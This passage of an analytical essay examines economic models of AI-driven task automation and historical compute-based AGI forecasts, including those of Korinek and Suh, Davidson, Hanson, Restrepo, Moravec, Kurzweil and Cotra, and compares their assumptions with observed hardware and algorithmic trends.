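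The two AGI scenarios assume instead that there is a hardest human task, on the grounds that the brain's own computing capacity is finite. Korinek and Suh call its complexity *I*ᵐᵃˣ and spread tasks evenly over the logarithm of complexity, so that each tenfold range contains the same share of them:

$$\Phi(i) = \frac{\log i}{\log I^{\max}}, \qquad I^{\max} = I_0 e^{gT}$$

The logarithm of the index rises in a straight line, so the automated share does too:

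$$\Phi(I(t)) = \frac{\log I_0 + gt}{\log I_0 + gT}$$

The automated share reaches 100% in year *T*. Starting from 60.8%, machines take over another 2% of all tasks each year if *T* is 20, and 7.8% each year if *T* is 5. The straight line is also a choice, which Korinek and Suh make by setting the exponent *β* in the general formula to 1. If *β* were 2, harder tasks would be scarcer, and a quarter of today's unautomated tasks would remain halfway to year *T*, compared with half on the straight line.

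The fourth scenario, a "bout of automation", is a weighted average of the two distributions. AI quickly automates a large block of tasks, leaving a long tail that machines cannot take over, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. For example, if half of today's unautomated tasks were in that block and AI automated them within five years, the unautomated share would fall from 39% to about 19% by year five, and then by only 1% a year.

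### What the historical record can settle

A record of past automation can show the product *λg* but not *λ* or *g* separately. If the unautomated share has been shrinking by 1% a year, the index may have been rising slowly through a range of complexity with many tasks, or quickly through a range with few.

With an index that doubles every two years, *λ* must be 0.029, so each doubling of compute automates about 2% of the remaining tasks. With an index that doubles every six months, *λ* must be 0.0072, and each doubling automates 0.5% of them. Both values fit the past equally well, but they give different forecasts when the growth of compute changes. If *λ* is 0.029 and the index doubles every six months from now on, *λg* rises to 0.04 and the unautomated share falls by 4% a year, from 39% to about 18% after 20 years. At the old pace it would fall to 32%. A forecaster who had assumed six-month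 doublings all along would expect no acceleration and would still predict 32%.

The table shows how much work remains for people alone under each assumption. All four rows start from Korinek and Suh's initial share.

| Assumption | Today | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, *λg* = 0.01 | 39% | 37% | 35% | 32% |
| Pareto, *λg* = 0.04 | 39% | 32% | 26% | 18% |
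| Bounded, *T* = 20 | 39% | 29% | 20% | 0% |
| Bounded, *T* = 5 | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It is unclear which doubling time to use in the calculation, because Korinek and Suh define complexity by inference compute but chart training compute. The price-performance of AI chips, which doubles about every 1.7 years, is closer to their definition because it determines how much inference a firm can afford.

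The same ambiguity appears in the paper's two abstracts. In the version that Korinek and Suh issued through the National Bureau of Economic Research, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. In the other version, they may do so if the distribution of tasks has a thick enough tail. Both wordings date from March 2024, so the difference doesn't reflect a later change of mind. In the Pareto case the two conditions are equivalent, because the result depends only on the product *λg*, which falls with either a thicker tail (lower *λ*) or slower progress (lower *g*).

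In the AGI scenarios the growth rate of compute drops out completely, because Korinek and Suh placed the hardest task wherever the index would be after Hinton's 20 or 5 years. Writing Φ₀ for the initial share of 60.8%, the formula for the automated share simplifies to

$$\Phi(I(t)) = \Phi_0 + (1 - \Phi_0)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

which does not contain *g* at all. Doubling times of two years and two weeks would give the same date for full automation. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, was open about the status of these numbers: he put the chance of each scenario, including business as usual, at more than 10%, and described this as his own subjective assessment.

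Compute would help forecasters estimate when full automation will arrive if they had an independent measure of the hardest task's complexity. If that complexity were about 1,000 times today's index, the index would reach it in about 20 years if it doubled every two years, or about five years if it doubled every six months. These happen to be the two ends of Hinton's range.

Fixing the date first also implies that tasks differ too little in the compute they need. Read literally, the bounded formula and the initial share together determine how many times more compute the hardest task takes than the easiest. With *T* at five years and a doubling every two years, that ratio is only about 80. This can't be right for any real economy, because adding two numbers takes one operation. A six-month doubling time raises the ratio to about 50 million, which is less absurd but still small for a scale that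 is supposed to run from adding two numbers to everything a brain can do.

Wages in the model depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. Automation pushes wages up by raising output, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in new capital makes labour scarce again and raises wages. If automation outruns investment, labour stops being scarce, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital that could do the same job. With a Pareto distribution and Korinek and Suh's other settings, wages keep rising in the long run as long as the unautomated share shrinks by no more than 18% a year. In both bounded scenarios, wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster one. In the mixed scenario, they collapse early and recover from around year nine.

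The wage result also provides a rough check on *λ*. When automation is slow, long-run wage growth in the Pareto case is *λg* divided by 1 − *σ*, where *σ* measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. Korinek and Suh set *σ* at 0.5, so automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% wage growth. When they wrote, training compute had been doubling every six months for about a decade. If each doubling automated 2% of the remaining tasks, about 4% would be automated each year and wages would grow by about 8%. Wages in rich countries had grown far more slowly than that, so either training compute is the wrong index or each doubling automates far less than 2% of the remaining tasks.

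### From complexity to FLOP

A forecaster can get a little further by stating how much more compute full automation needs than partial automation. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, so tasks that made up more of the wage bill counted for more.

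In his summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess is that training a system that can do everything takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap. For shares in between, he interpolates between the two requirements.

If Davidson's interpolation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20% of cognitive tasks, because four such increases have to cover the remaining 80%. If the index doubles every two years, each tenfold increase automates about 13% of all tasks in Korinek and Suh's slower AGI scenario and about 2.5% in their business-as-usual scenario. The highest and lowest figures differ eightfold, entirely because of different assumptions about tasks. The comparison is rough, since Davidson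 counts only cognitive work.

A gap of this kind gives the length of a transition without giving its starting date, which is a sensible thing to want when the absolute requirements are so uncertain. The length still depends on which growth rate one uses:

- At the 49% a year by which the price-performance of AI chips has been growing, a 10,000-fold increase takes 23 years.
- If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms double its effect, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the transition takes four years.
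- Davidson's model gives about three years, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which implies growth of more than 21-fold a year.

Growth is faster in Davidson's model because investors spend more as AGI approaches, and partly capable systems help develop better chips and algorithms. His three-year estimate therefore does not extrapolate any historical trend, although recent growth in training compute has come closer to the rate it implies than Moore's law does. The estimate also depends on the gap being 10,000-fold. At tenfold growth a year, a 100-fold gap would take two years to close and a million-fold gap would take six.

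*GATE* adopts Davidson's gap and adds an end point in FLOP. Three numbers define its curve: the share of tasks that AI can already do, *f*₀; the effective compute needed to train a system that can do essentially all of them, *C*\*; and the gap Δ, in powers of ten, between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete. For effective compute *C* anywhere inside the gap, the automated share is

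$$f(C) = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} C^{*} - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

The share stays at *f*₀ below the gap and is 100% above it. If effective compute grows exponentially, the share stays flat for a while, then rises linearly over time until it reaches 100%. This is Korinek and Suh's bounded case with an initial waiting period. The end point is now a quantity of compute, so faster growth brings forward the date of full automation.

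Nobody knows *C*\*. *GATE* lets its users choose the value, and in an appendix it cites 10³⁶ FLOP as Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train AGI. With a gap of 10,000, automation would start to rise at 10³² FLOP. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025, it passes 10³² around 2030 and 10³⁶ around 2034. If budgets and training times stop growing, better chips and algorithms alone multiply effective compute by about three each year, and it passes the same two points in about 2036 and 2045. This calculation illustrates the curve and is not *GATE*'s own forecast. It ignores algorithmic progress before 2025, which would make all four dates earlier. For each factor of ten by which the 10³⁶ estimate is off, the dates move by one year in the fast case and about two in the slow one.

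Epoch AI's modellers choose *f*₀ so that spending on computing, as a share of output, is the same in their simulated economy as in the real world. Like Korinek and Suh's 60.8%, the value is chosen to make the rest of the model fit rather than found by going through a list of jobs.

*GATE* improves on the single index by giving training and inference compute separate roles. Training compute, with some help from extra inference, determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how much of each task it does. *GATE* expresses this amount as a number of "digital workers", which is the compute assigned to a task divided by the compute needed for one worker's output. The compute needed per worker rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task. For example, a system may be able to review contracts when there are only enough chips to review a tenth of them. A curve that shows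 70% of tasks as automatable therefore does not show how much of that work machines actually do.

*GATE* still ranks every task on one scale, which Epoch AI's modellers list among its simplifications. It does not distinguish between manual and cognitive work or allow for new tasks. The modellers note that the model could use any other curve, but they see no particular reason in the available evidence to prefer one.

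### Falling prices instead of a threshold

Long before these models, the economist Robin Hanson assumed in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) that a computer could do any job at some price, so his model has no threshold of feasibility. He also assumed that the price of computers halved every two years for reasons outside the model. The model ranks jobs from 0 to 1 by how much more productive a person is than a computer. Computers do the jobs below a border, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up, so there is no particular date when someone invents machine intelligence.

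Hanson first calculated growth in a simpler version, with one sudden switch from human to machine labour. Each source of growth counts in proportion to its importance in production, and the denominator captures the effect of reinvesting the proceeds. Before the switch, the sources are general technology growing at 1% a year, population growing at 1.5% and computer prices falling at 34.7%, which is a halving every two years in natural logarithms:

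$$\frac{0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.015 + 0.02 \times 0.347}{1 - 0.5 - 0.02} \approx 4.3\%$$

Computers have a weight of only 0.02 here, but their price falls so fast that they still account for about a third of the growth. After the switch, computers do the work of labour and take over its weight of 0.25:

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.347}{1 - 0.5 - 0.27} \approx 45\%$$

After the switch, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If some jobs, with a weight of 0.05, remain exclusively human, it doubles every 27 months. The hardware trend matters much more after the switch than before, accounting for about nine tenths of the growth. If the price of computing halved every 3.7 years, as Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs between 2015 and 2022, annual growth would be 26% instead of 45%.

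Hanson estimated how long computers might take to go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75%. In his example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75% mark of the line as in the job at the 25% mark. Wages also fall to a third of their earlier level relative to output per head, because people are squeezed from three quarters of the jobs into one quarter. The price of computers relative to output per head therefore has to fall ninefold. With computer prices halving every two years and output per head growing by 22% a year, this takes about four years.

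The factor of three was only an example. If people's advantage were 1,000 times as large at the 75% mark, and nothing else changed, the same transition would take about 14 years. The curve of human advantage helps determine how quickly tasks are automated in Hanson's model, as the task distribution does in Korinek and Suh's, and it is just as hard to observe. Wages also depend on it. If the advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If it rises without limit, and quickly enough towards the last jobs, wages can keep growing, as they can in Korinek and Suh's model when the task distribution has a thick tail.

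The one date Hanson mentioned came from his 1998 projection of long-run economic growth, which suggested that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and the economy has not begun to double that fast.

### When algorithms hold things up

Restrepo is interested mainly in what happens after AGI, when compute affects the economy more directly. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food or energy, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes extremely valuable, whereas it can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of supplementary work. Given AGI and ever more compute, the economy ends up using compute in every kind of bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output *Y* then becomes

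$$Y = A\,(Q + C_H)$$

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *C*ₕ is the compute that it would take to replicate the whole human workforce in its most compute-intensive work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Since *Q* keeps growing and *C*ₕ does not, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. A worker earns the value of the compute that he or she saves, so wages level off while output carries on growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

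How soon this happens depends on the size of *C*ₕ. Restrepo calculates it by multiplying the number of people by estimates of the brain's computing power, which gives 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s for 8 billion people. The world's AI chips had a combined speed of about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s in January 2026. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the human total in 7 to 14 years. The formula would then give workers half of all income, provided AGI existed by then.

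Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research. Output then grows faster than compute but does not explode, because he takes the growth rate of compute as given. Korinek and Suh, who let the stock of capital grow along with output, find that automating enough research can lead to infinite output in finite time. Much of this difference comes from the assumption about where growth in compute comes from.

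The part of Restrepo's paper that matters most for using compute as an index is his account of the path to AGI, which depends on whether compute or algorithms are the constraint. If compute is the constraint, the economy gradually automates each worker's tasks in order of how much compute they need. This is the path that Korinek and Suh's index describes. If algorithms are the constraint, there is already enough compute for a task when somebody discovers how to automate it, so automation happens immediately and wages can jump or fall suddenly. A chart of compute then can't be used to predict which task will be automated next or when. Restrepo expects that the real path could combine both, with compute delaying the automation of some tasks and algorithms delaying that of others.

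Even when compute is the constraint, the forecast dates depend mostly on how much compute the forecaster assumes each task needs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a short preprint, distinguishes between cognitive and physical tasks. In its numerical example, compute grows by about 22% a year, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Under these assumptions, machines can take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92.

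These dates also rest on a mistake about units. Bara starts with world AI capacity of 10²² FLOP a year, but the world's AI chips can do roughly that much in a second, and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. With this correction, there is enough compute for the cognitive task immediately and for the physical task in about six years. The example also has a workforce of only half a million people. Using *GATE*'s figure of 3.6 billion workers worldwide puts the physical task about 50 years away. The growth rate of compute is the same in all three calculations.

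*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, presents the newest model in this literature. The model leaves out compute and sets the path of automation to 2030 directly, with inputs that include the share of tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it raises productivity in each task. It has a single kind of capital, which doesn't distinguish chips from other equipment. Like Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it can't turn a hardware trend into a date for automation. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, compared with 1.6% higher in the mildest. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each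 of eight cognitive tasks, along with questions about its use and effects, and the median answers were close to the middle scenario.

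## How have forecasts based on Moore's law turned out?

The best-known forecasts of this kind follow one recipe, which uses the human brain to estimate how much compute a machine needs. Suppose matching a person takes *R* operations per second, and a fixed budget buys *C*₀ operations per second in year *t*₀ and twice as many every *D* years. The machine then becomes affordable in year

$$t = t_0 + D \log_2 \frac{R}{C_0}$$

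The choice of budget matters as much as the estimate of *R*. A billion dollars buys a million times as much hardware as $1,000, which makes the forecast date 40 years earlier if computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec began making these estimates in the early 1970s, when he was working on computer vision and found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow for it. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and arrived at about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers had. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounted how the estimate and the date then changed:

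| When he made the forecast | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

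Moravec's first forecast assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. Nobody started one, so he later based his forecast on cheaper machines. His predicted date became more than four decades later, partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but mostly because the assumed budget fell from billions of dollars to $1,000.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, derived the last estimate from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

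$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and a third would have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times the computing power to win.

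Anders Sandberg, who commented alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too low, but a smaller ratio implies that it is too high. Sandberg's other method, counting signals between columns of cells in the cortex, does give a higher figure, 10 billion MIPS. The estimates from his two methods therefore differ by a factor of at least 1,000. Moravec defended scaling by volume by arguing that one large neuron could evolve as easily as two small ones. He conceded that the retina might be more or less efficient than the average piece of brain.

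Moravec expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. A computer running an AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, so reaching that level would take 17.6 doublings. Power had been doubling every year, a rate that would have reached the target in about 2016. Reaching the target by 2030 required a doubling only every 1.8 years, so the forecast allowed for a slowdown.

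Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape and computing power as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands that had flooded half a century earlier, and the water had now reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he thought would be under water within another fifty years, or by about 2048. The water level is an automation index, and the terrain corresponds to the distribution of tasks in Korinek and Suh's model.

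### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many AI researchers in 1998 thought human-level machines were centuries away, since half a century of work had produced so little. Moravec replied that for thirty of those years, the computers AI researchers used had hardly improved. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the power of an insect's brain.

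The reason was that AI laboratories' budget for each machine fell as fast as the price of computing, so AI did not get more compute. Moravec (1998) explained in *Power and Presence* that laboratories used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. The second of the four links therefore failed for thirty years while the first held. Once machines could hardly get any cheaper, AI began to benefit from progress in hardware. The computing power available to a program doubled yearly from 1990, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

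This timing fits Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace, but it doesn't rule out McCarthy's, since researchers had better ideas in the 1990s as well as faster machines. Chess is more informative because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for publicity, and chess programs kept improving throughout the stall.

Hanson pointed out that Moravec's argument was ambiguous about whether progress depended on the median AI researcher's computer or on the largest computer that any AI researcher could use. If it depended on the median, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the largest, Moravec needed to show that no one in AI had a big computer before 1990.

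Moravec answered that AI as a whole had never been able to afford a real supercomputer. Some laboratories had the Connection Machine, a specialised parallel computer, but he had never got more than about 40 MIPS from one with 4,096 processors, while his desktop workstation managed 20. He accepted that concentrating resources would help up to a point, and that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would gain about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would cost the field 90% of its funding. In a rough model he wrote for the exchange, a thousand researchers reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million machines have enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could do all the trial and error needed.

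Hanson wanted a formula for how progress depends on both machines and people, and Moravec didn't have one. Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Progress had followed computing power in chess, vision and speech, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need fast machines. They worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no evidence that faster hardware would help with those problems.

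A few companies have since run something like Hanson's experiment by concentrating enormous resources on single training runs. As a result, the largest machine has become a much better guide to the frontier than the median one. Moravec partly anticipated this. He suggested that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers, and he predicted that big computers would train programs to be copied onto smaller ones. He guessed that the big computers might have 1,000 times the power of those in robots, but the ratio for a data centre like Colossus 2 is far higher.

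### Kurzweil's longer curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method, but with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power and faster growth in hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this around 2020. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ and kept roughly the same date. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing indistinguishably from a person, and that the "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, would come in 2045.

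Kurzweil's first estimate requires 200 times as much computing power as Moravec's, yet he expected it about a decade sooner because he thought the growth in computing power was accelerating. Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998, his forecast implies a doubling about every ten months.

He also argued that the trend would continue beyond any particular technology. Computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and each time one technology approached its limits, another took over. Moore's law described only the fifth of these, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth. The historical evidence is thinner than the list of five suggests, because Nordhaus found almost no fall in the cost of computing before 1945. The steep part of the curve therefore covers only vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated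 circuits, with two changes between them. Computers still run on integrated circuits, so nobody yet knows whether a sixth technology will take over on schedule.

### Brain estimates and dates

In 2020, Joe Carlsmith examined the brain estimates much more carefully for Open Philanthropy, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating each crossing takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the whole brain needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought that, if someone wrote the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do everything the brain does, and he gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

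The faster compute grows, the less the forecast date depends on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. Each factor of ten in that estimate moves the date by 5.6 years at the recent pace for AI chips, and by 8.3 years at the slower pace that Cotra assumed. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers four factors of ten, which spreads the date over 33 years at Cotra's pace. If the forecast uses training compute, which doubles every 5.2 months, the same range spreads the date over less than six years.

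### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil dated the machine that could *run* a humanlike mind. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead asked when somebody could afford to *train* transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and allowed ten times as much for a machine, because of how crude the model designs of 2020 seemed to be. Her main formula for the cost of training is

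$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the compute the model uses in each second of running at human speed, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. *P* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. *K* and *α* convert *P* into the number of pieces of experience the model has to learn from. *H*, the effective horizon, is how many seconds each piece lasts. This is very short for predicting the next word, where feedback comes almost at once, but might be years for learning to run a company.

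Cotra regarded the horizon, *H*, as her largest source of uncertainty. The median training requirement is about 10³¹ FLOP for a horizon of seconds and about 10³⁸ FLOP for a horizon of years. Even the smaller figure is equivalent to about 30 million years of experience at human speed. She weighted these cases and combined them with other weighted anchors, including the computation in one human lifetime and the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution.

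To estimate what would be affordable, she assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then grow quickly until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that amount would double every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years.

The model gave a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, and Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was also 2050. In an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said she used affordability as a proxy because it was concrete, and that the real date could be earlier or later. Two years after the report, she moved her median to 2040. Her main reasons, given in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), were a lower bar for what counts as transformative,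 the possibility that training with short horizons would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in AI, none of which is a finding about Moore's law.

Cotra also corrected her hardware figure in 2022, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Her reference chip was outdated, which made the estimate two or three times too low. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third.

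### A tournament's view of the same inputs

Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) and 89 experts made predictions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some questions were about quantities similar to the inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put the superforecasters' median answers into the model. The last column below shows Epoch AI's estimates of what has happened since.

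| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Above $35 million by 2023 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months |
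| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |
| Implied median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 | |

The tournament's questions differed from Cotra's. The tournament asked about retail prices, for example, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts, and the tournament's question about algorithms covered only image recognition. Cotra's rates are also averages up to 2100, so a few years of data can't refute them. Still, every rate in the table has so far been faster than either forecast. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, which supplies the 4.2 × 10¹⁸ figure, judged both forecasts of FLOP per dollar wrong, but Cotra's closer.

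Spending accounts for more of the 40-year gap between the two dates than any other input. Many superforecasters took the current cost of a training run and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra asked how much a company could spend if it thought it was building something transformative, arrived at about $100 billion for a single run in 2040, and worked backwards. Her method, which relied on a judgement about corporate incentives and not on hardware, did much better. Some tournament forecasters based their predictions of hardware prices on data so old that the predictions were higher than current prices.

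With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. Their answer depended heavily on the definition of transformative AI, which required world output to exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the same group gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060.

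### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

Cotra's assumptions for 2025 imply that the largest training run would cost $1 billion and, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is very close for a five-year forecast of a quantity that grows fivefold a year, but it was partly luck. At her corrected price, $1 billion would have bought 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times what Grok 4 used.

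Cotra's date nevertheless looks late to most forecasters now. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the error mainly to faster algorithmic progress than expected. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the models. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 12 years at the actual rate and 22 at the modelled one. Algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by 3 each year instead of the expected 1.3, which explains about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Longer training runs, which the models had left out, explain much of the rest.

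Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input. She relied mostly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, since easy tasks leave less room for improvement than those at the frontier.

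When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the framework's favour because it matches current opinion. But current opinion is another forecast, made by people who have seen the same trends, so the agreement is little evidence that 2030 is right.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no evidence of how much the other needs. As an analogy, he noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that human-level AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, how much compute AI takes depends on what its designers know, and a new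 method could change the amount unpredictably. He expected researchers to find such a method well before the 2050s.

Cotra's model does let the requirement fall as algorithms improve, but Yudkowsky objected that a steady halving time can't represent the invention of a different kind of system. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the framework more for putting rough bounds on the date than for picking out a year. That defence is reasonable, but rough bounds are much less than people wanted from the forecast.

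Astral Codex Ten finds that no such change of method has occurred. Progress since 2020 has come largely from scaling up and refining the kind of system Cotra had in mind, which counts in her favor. Yudkowsky was closer on timing, because he thought that either the existing approach would succeed early or a new one would replace it, and the first now seems to be happening.

His argument about the brain has held up better than this suggests. Grok 4's training run used about 1/20,000 of the 10³¹ FLOP that Cotra took as the median for her short-horizon case. Algorithmic progress closes part of that gap, but nobody can say how much remains, because Cotra derived the 10³¹ figure from an estimate of the brain's computing power and a formula, not from a working system.

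The anchors are also hard to test against what AI systems do, because Cotra's *H* is the length of the lessons a model learned from, not the length of the tasks it can complete once trained. METR, an organisation that measures the length of those tasks, put one leading model's time horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten rules out the horizon of seconds because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. But a system that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do an hour's work, which if anything supports Cotra's short horizon.

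### The hardware that arrived

Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, its top consumer graphics card, in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 prices. Its rated speed is 105 trillion FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, just over the 10¹⁴ instructions per second that Moravec had forecast for the 2020s. The comparison is inexact because instructions and FLOPs differ, the card reaches its rated speed only on work that splits into parallel pieces, and the price excludes the rest of the computer. Correcting for these differences would change the result by perhaps a factor of ten, or five years of growth at the forecast rate, which is small for a forecast that covered 27 years and a 200,000-fold increase.

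His earlier hardware forecasts had mixed results. Supercomputers reached a trillion operations per second in the late 1990s, as he had expected two decades before. No humanlike machine followed, but by then he had come to think one would need a hundred times as much computing power. In 1998 he expected supercomputers to pass the new threshold within a decade, and in 2008 IBM's Roadrunner exceeded it tenfold.

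Moravec greatly overestimated how much memory computers would have. He thought they would keep about one megabyte for every MIPS, as they had throughout their history, and he noted that the brain seemed to follow the same rule. A machine that matched the brain would therefore have 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has about 32,000, roughly 3,000 times less. He also expected chips to begin using quantum interference devices around 2008, but manufacturers kept shrinking ordinary transistors.

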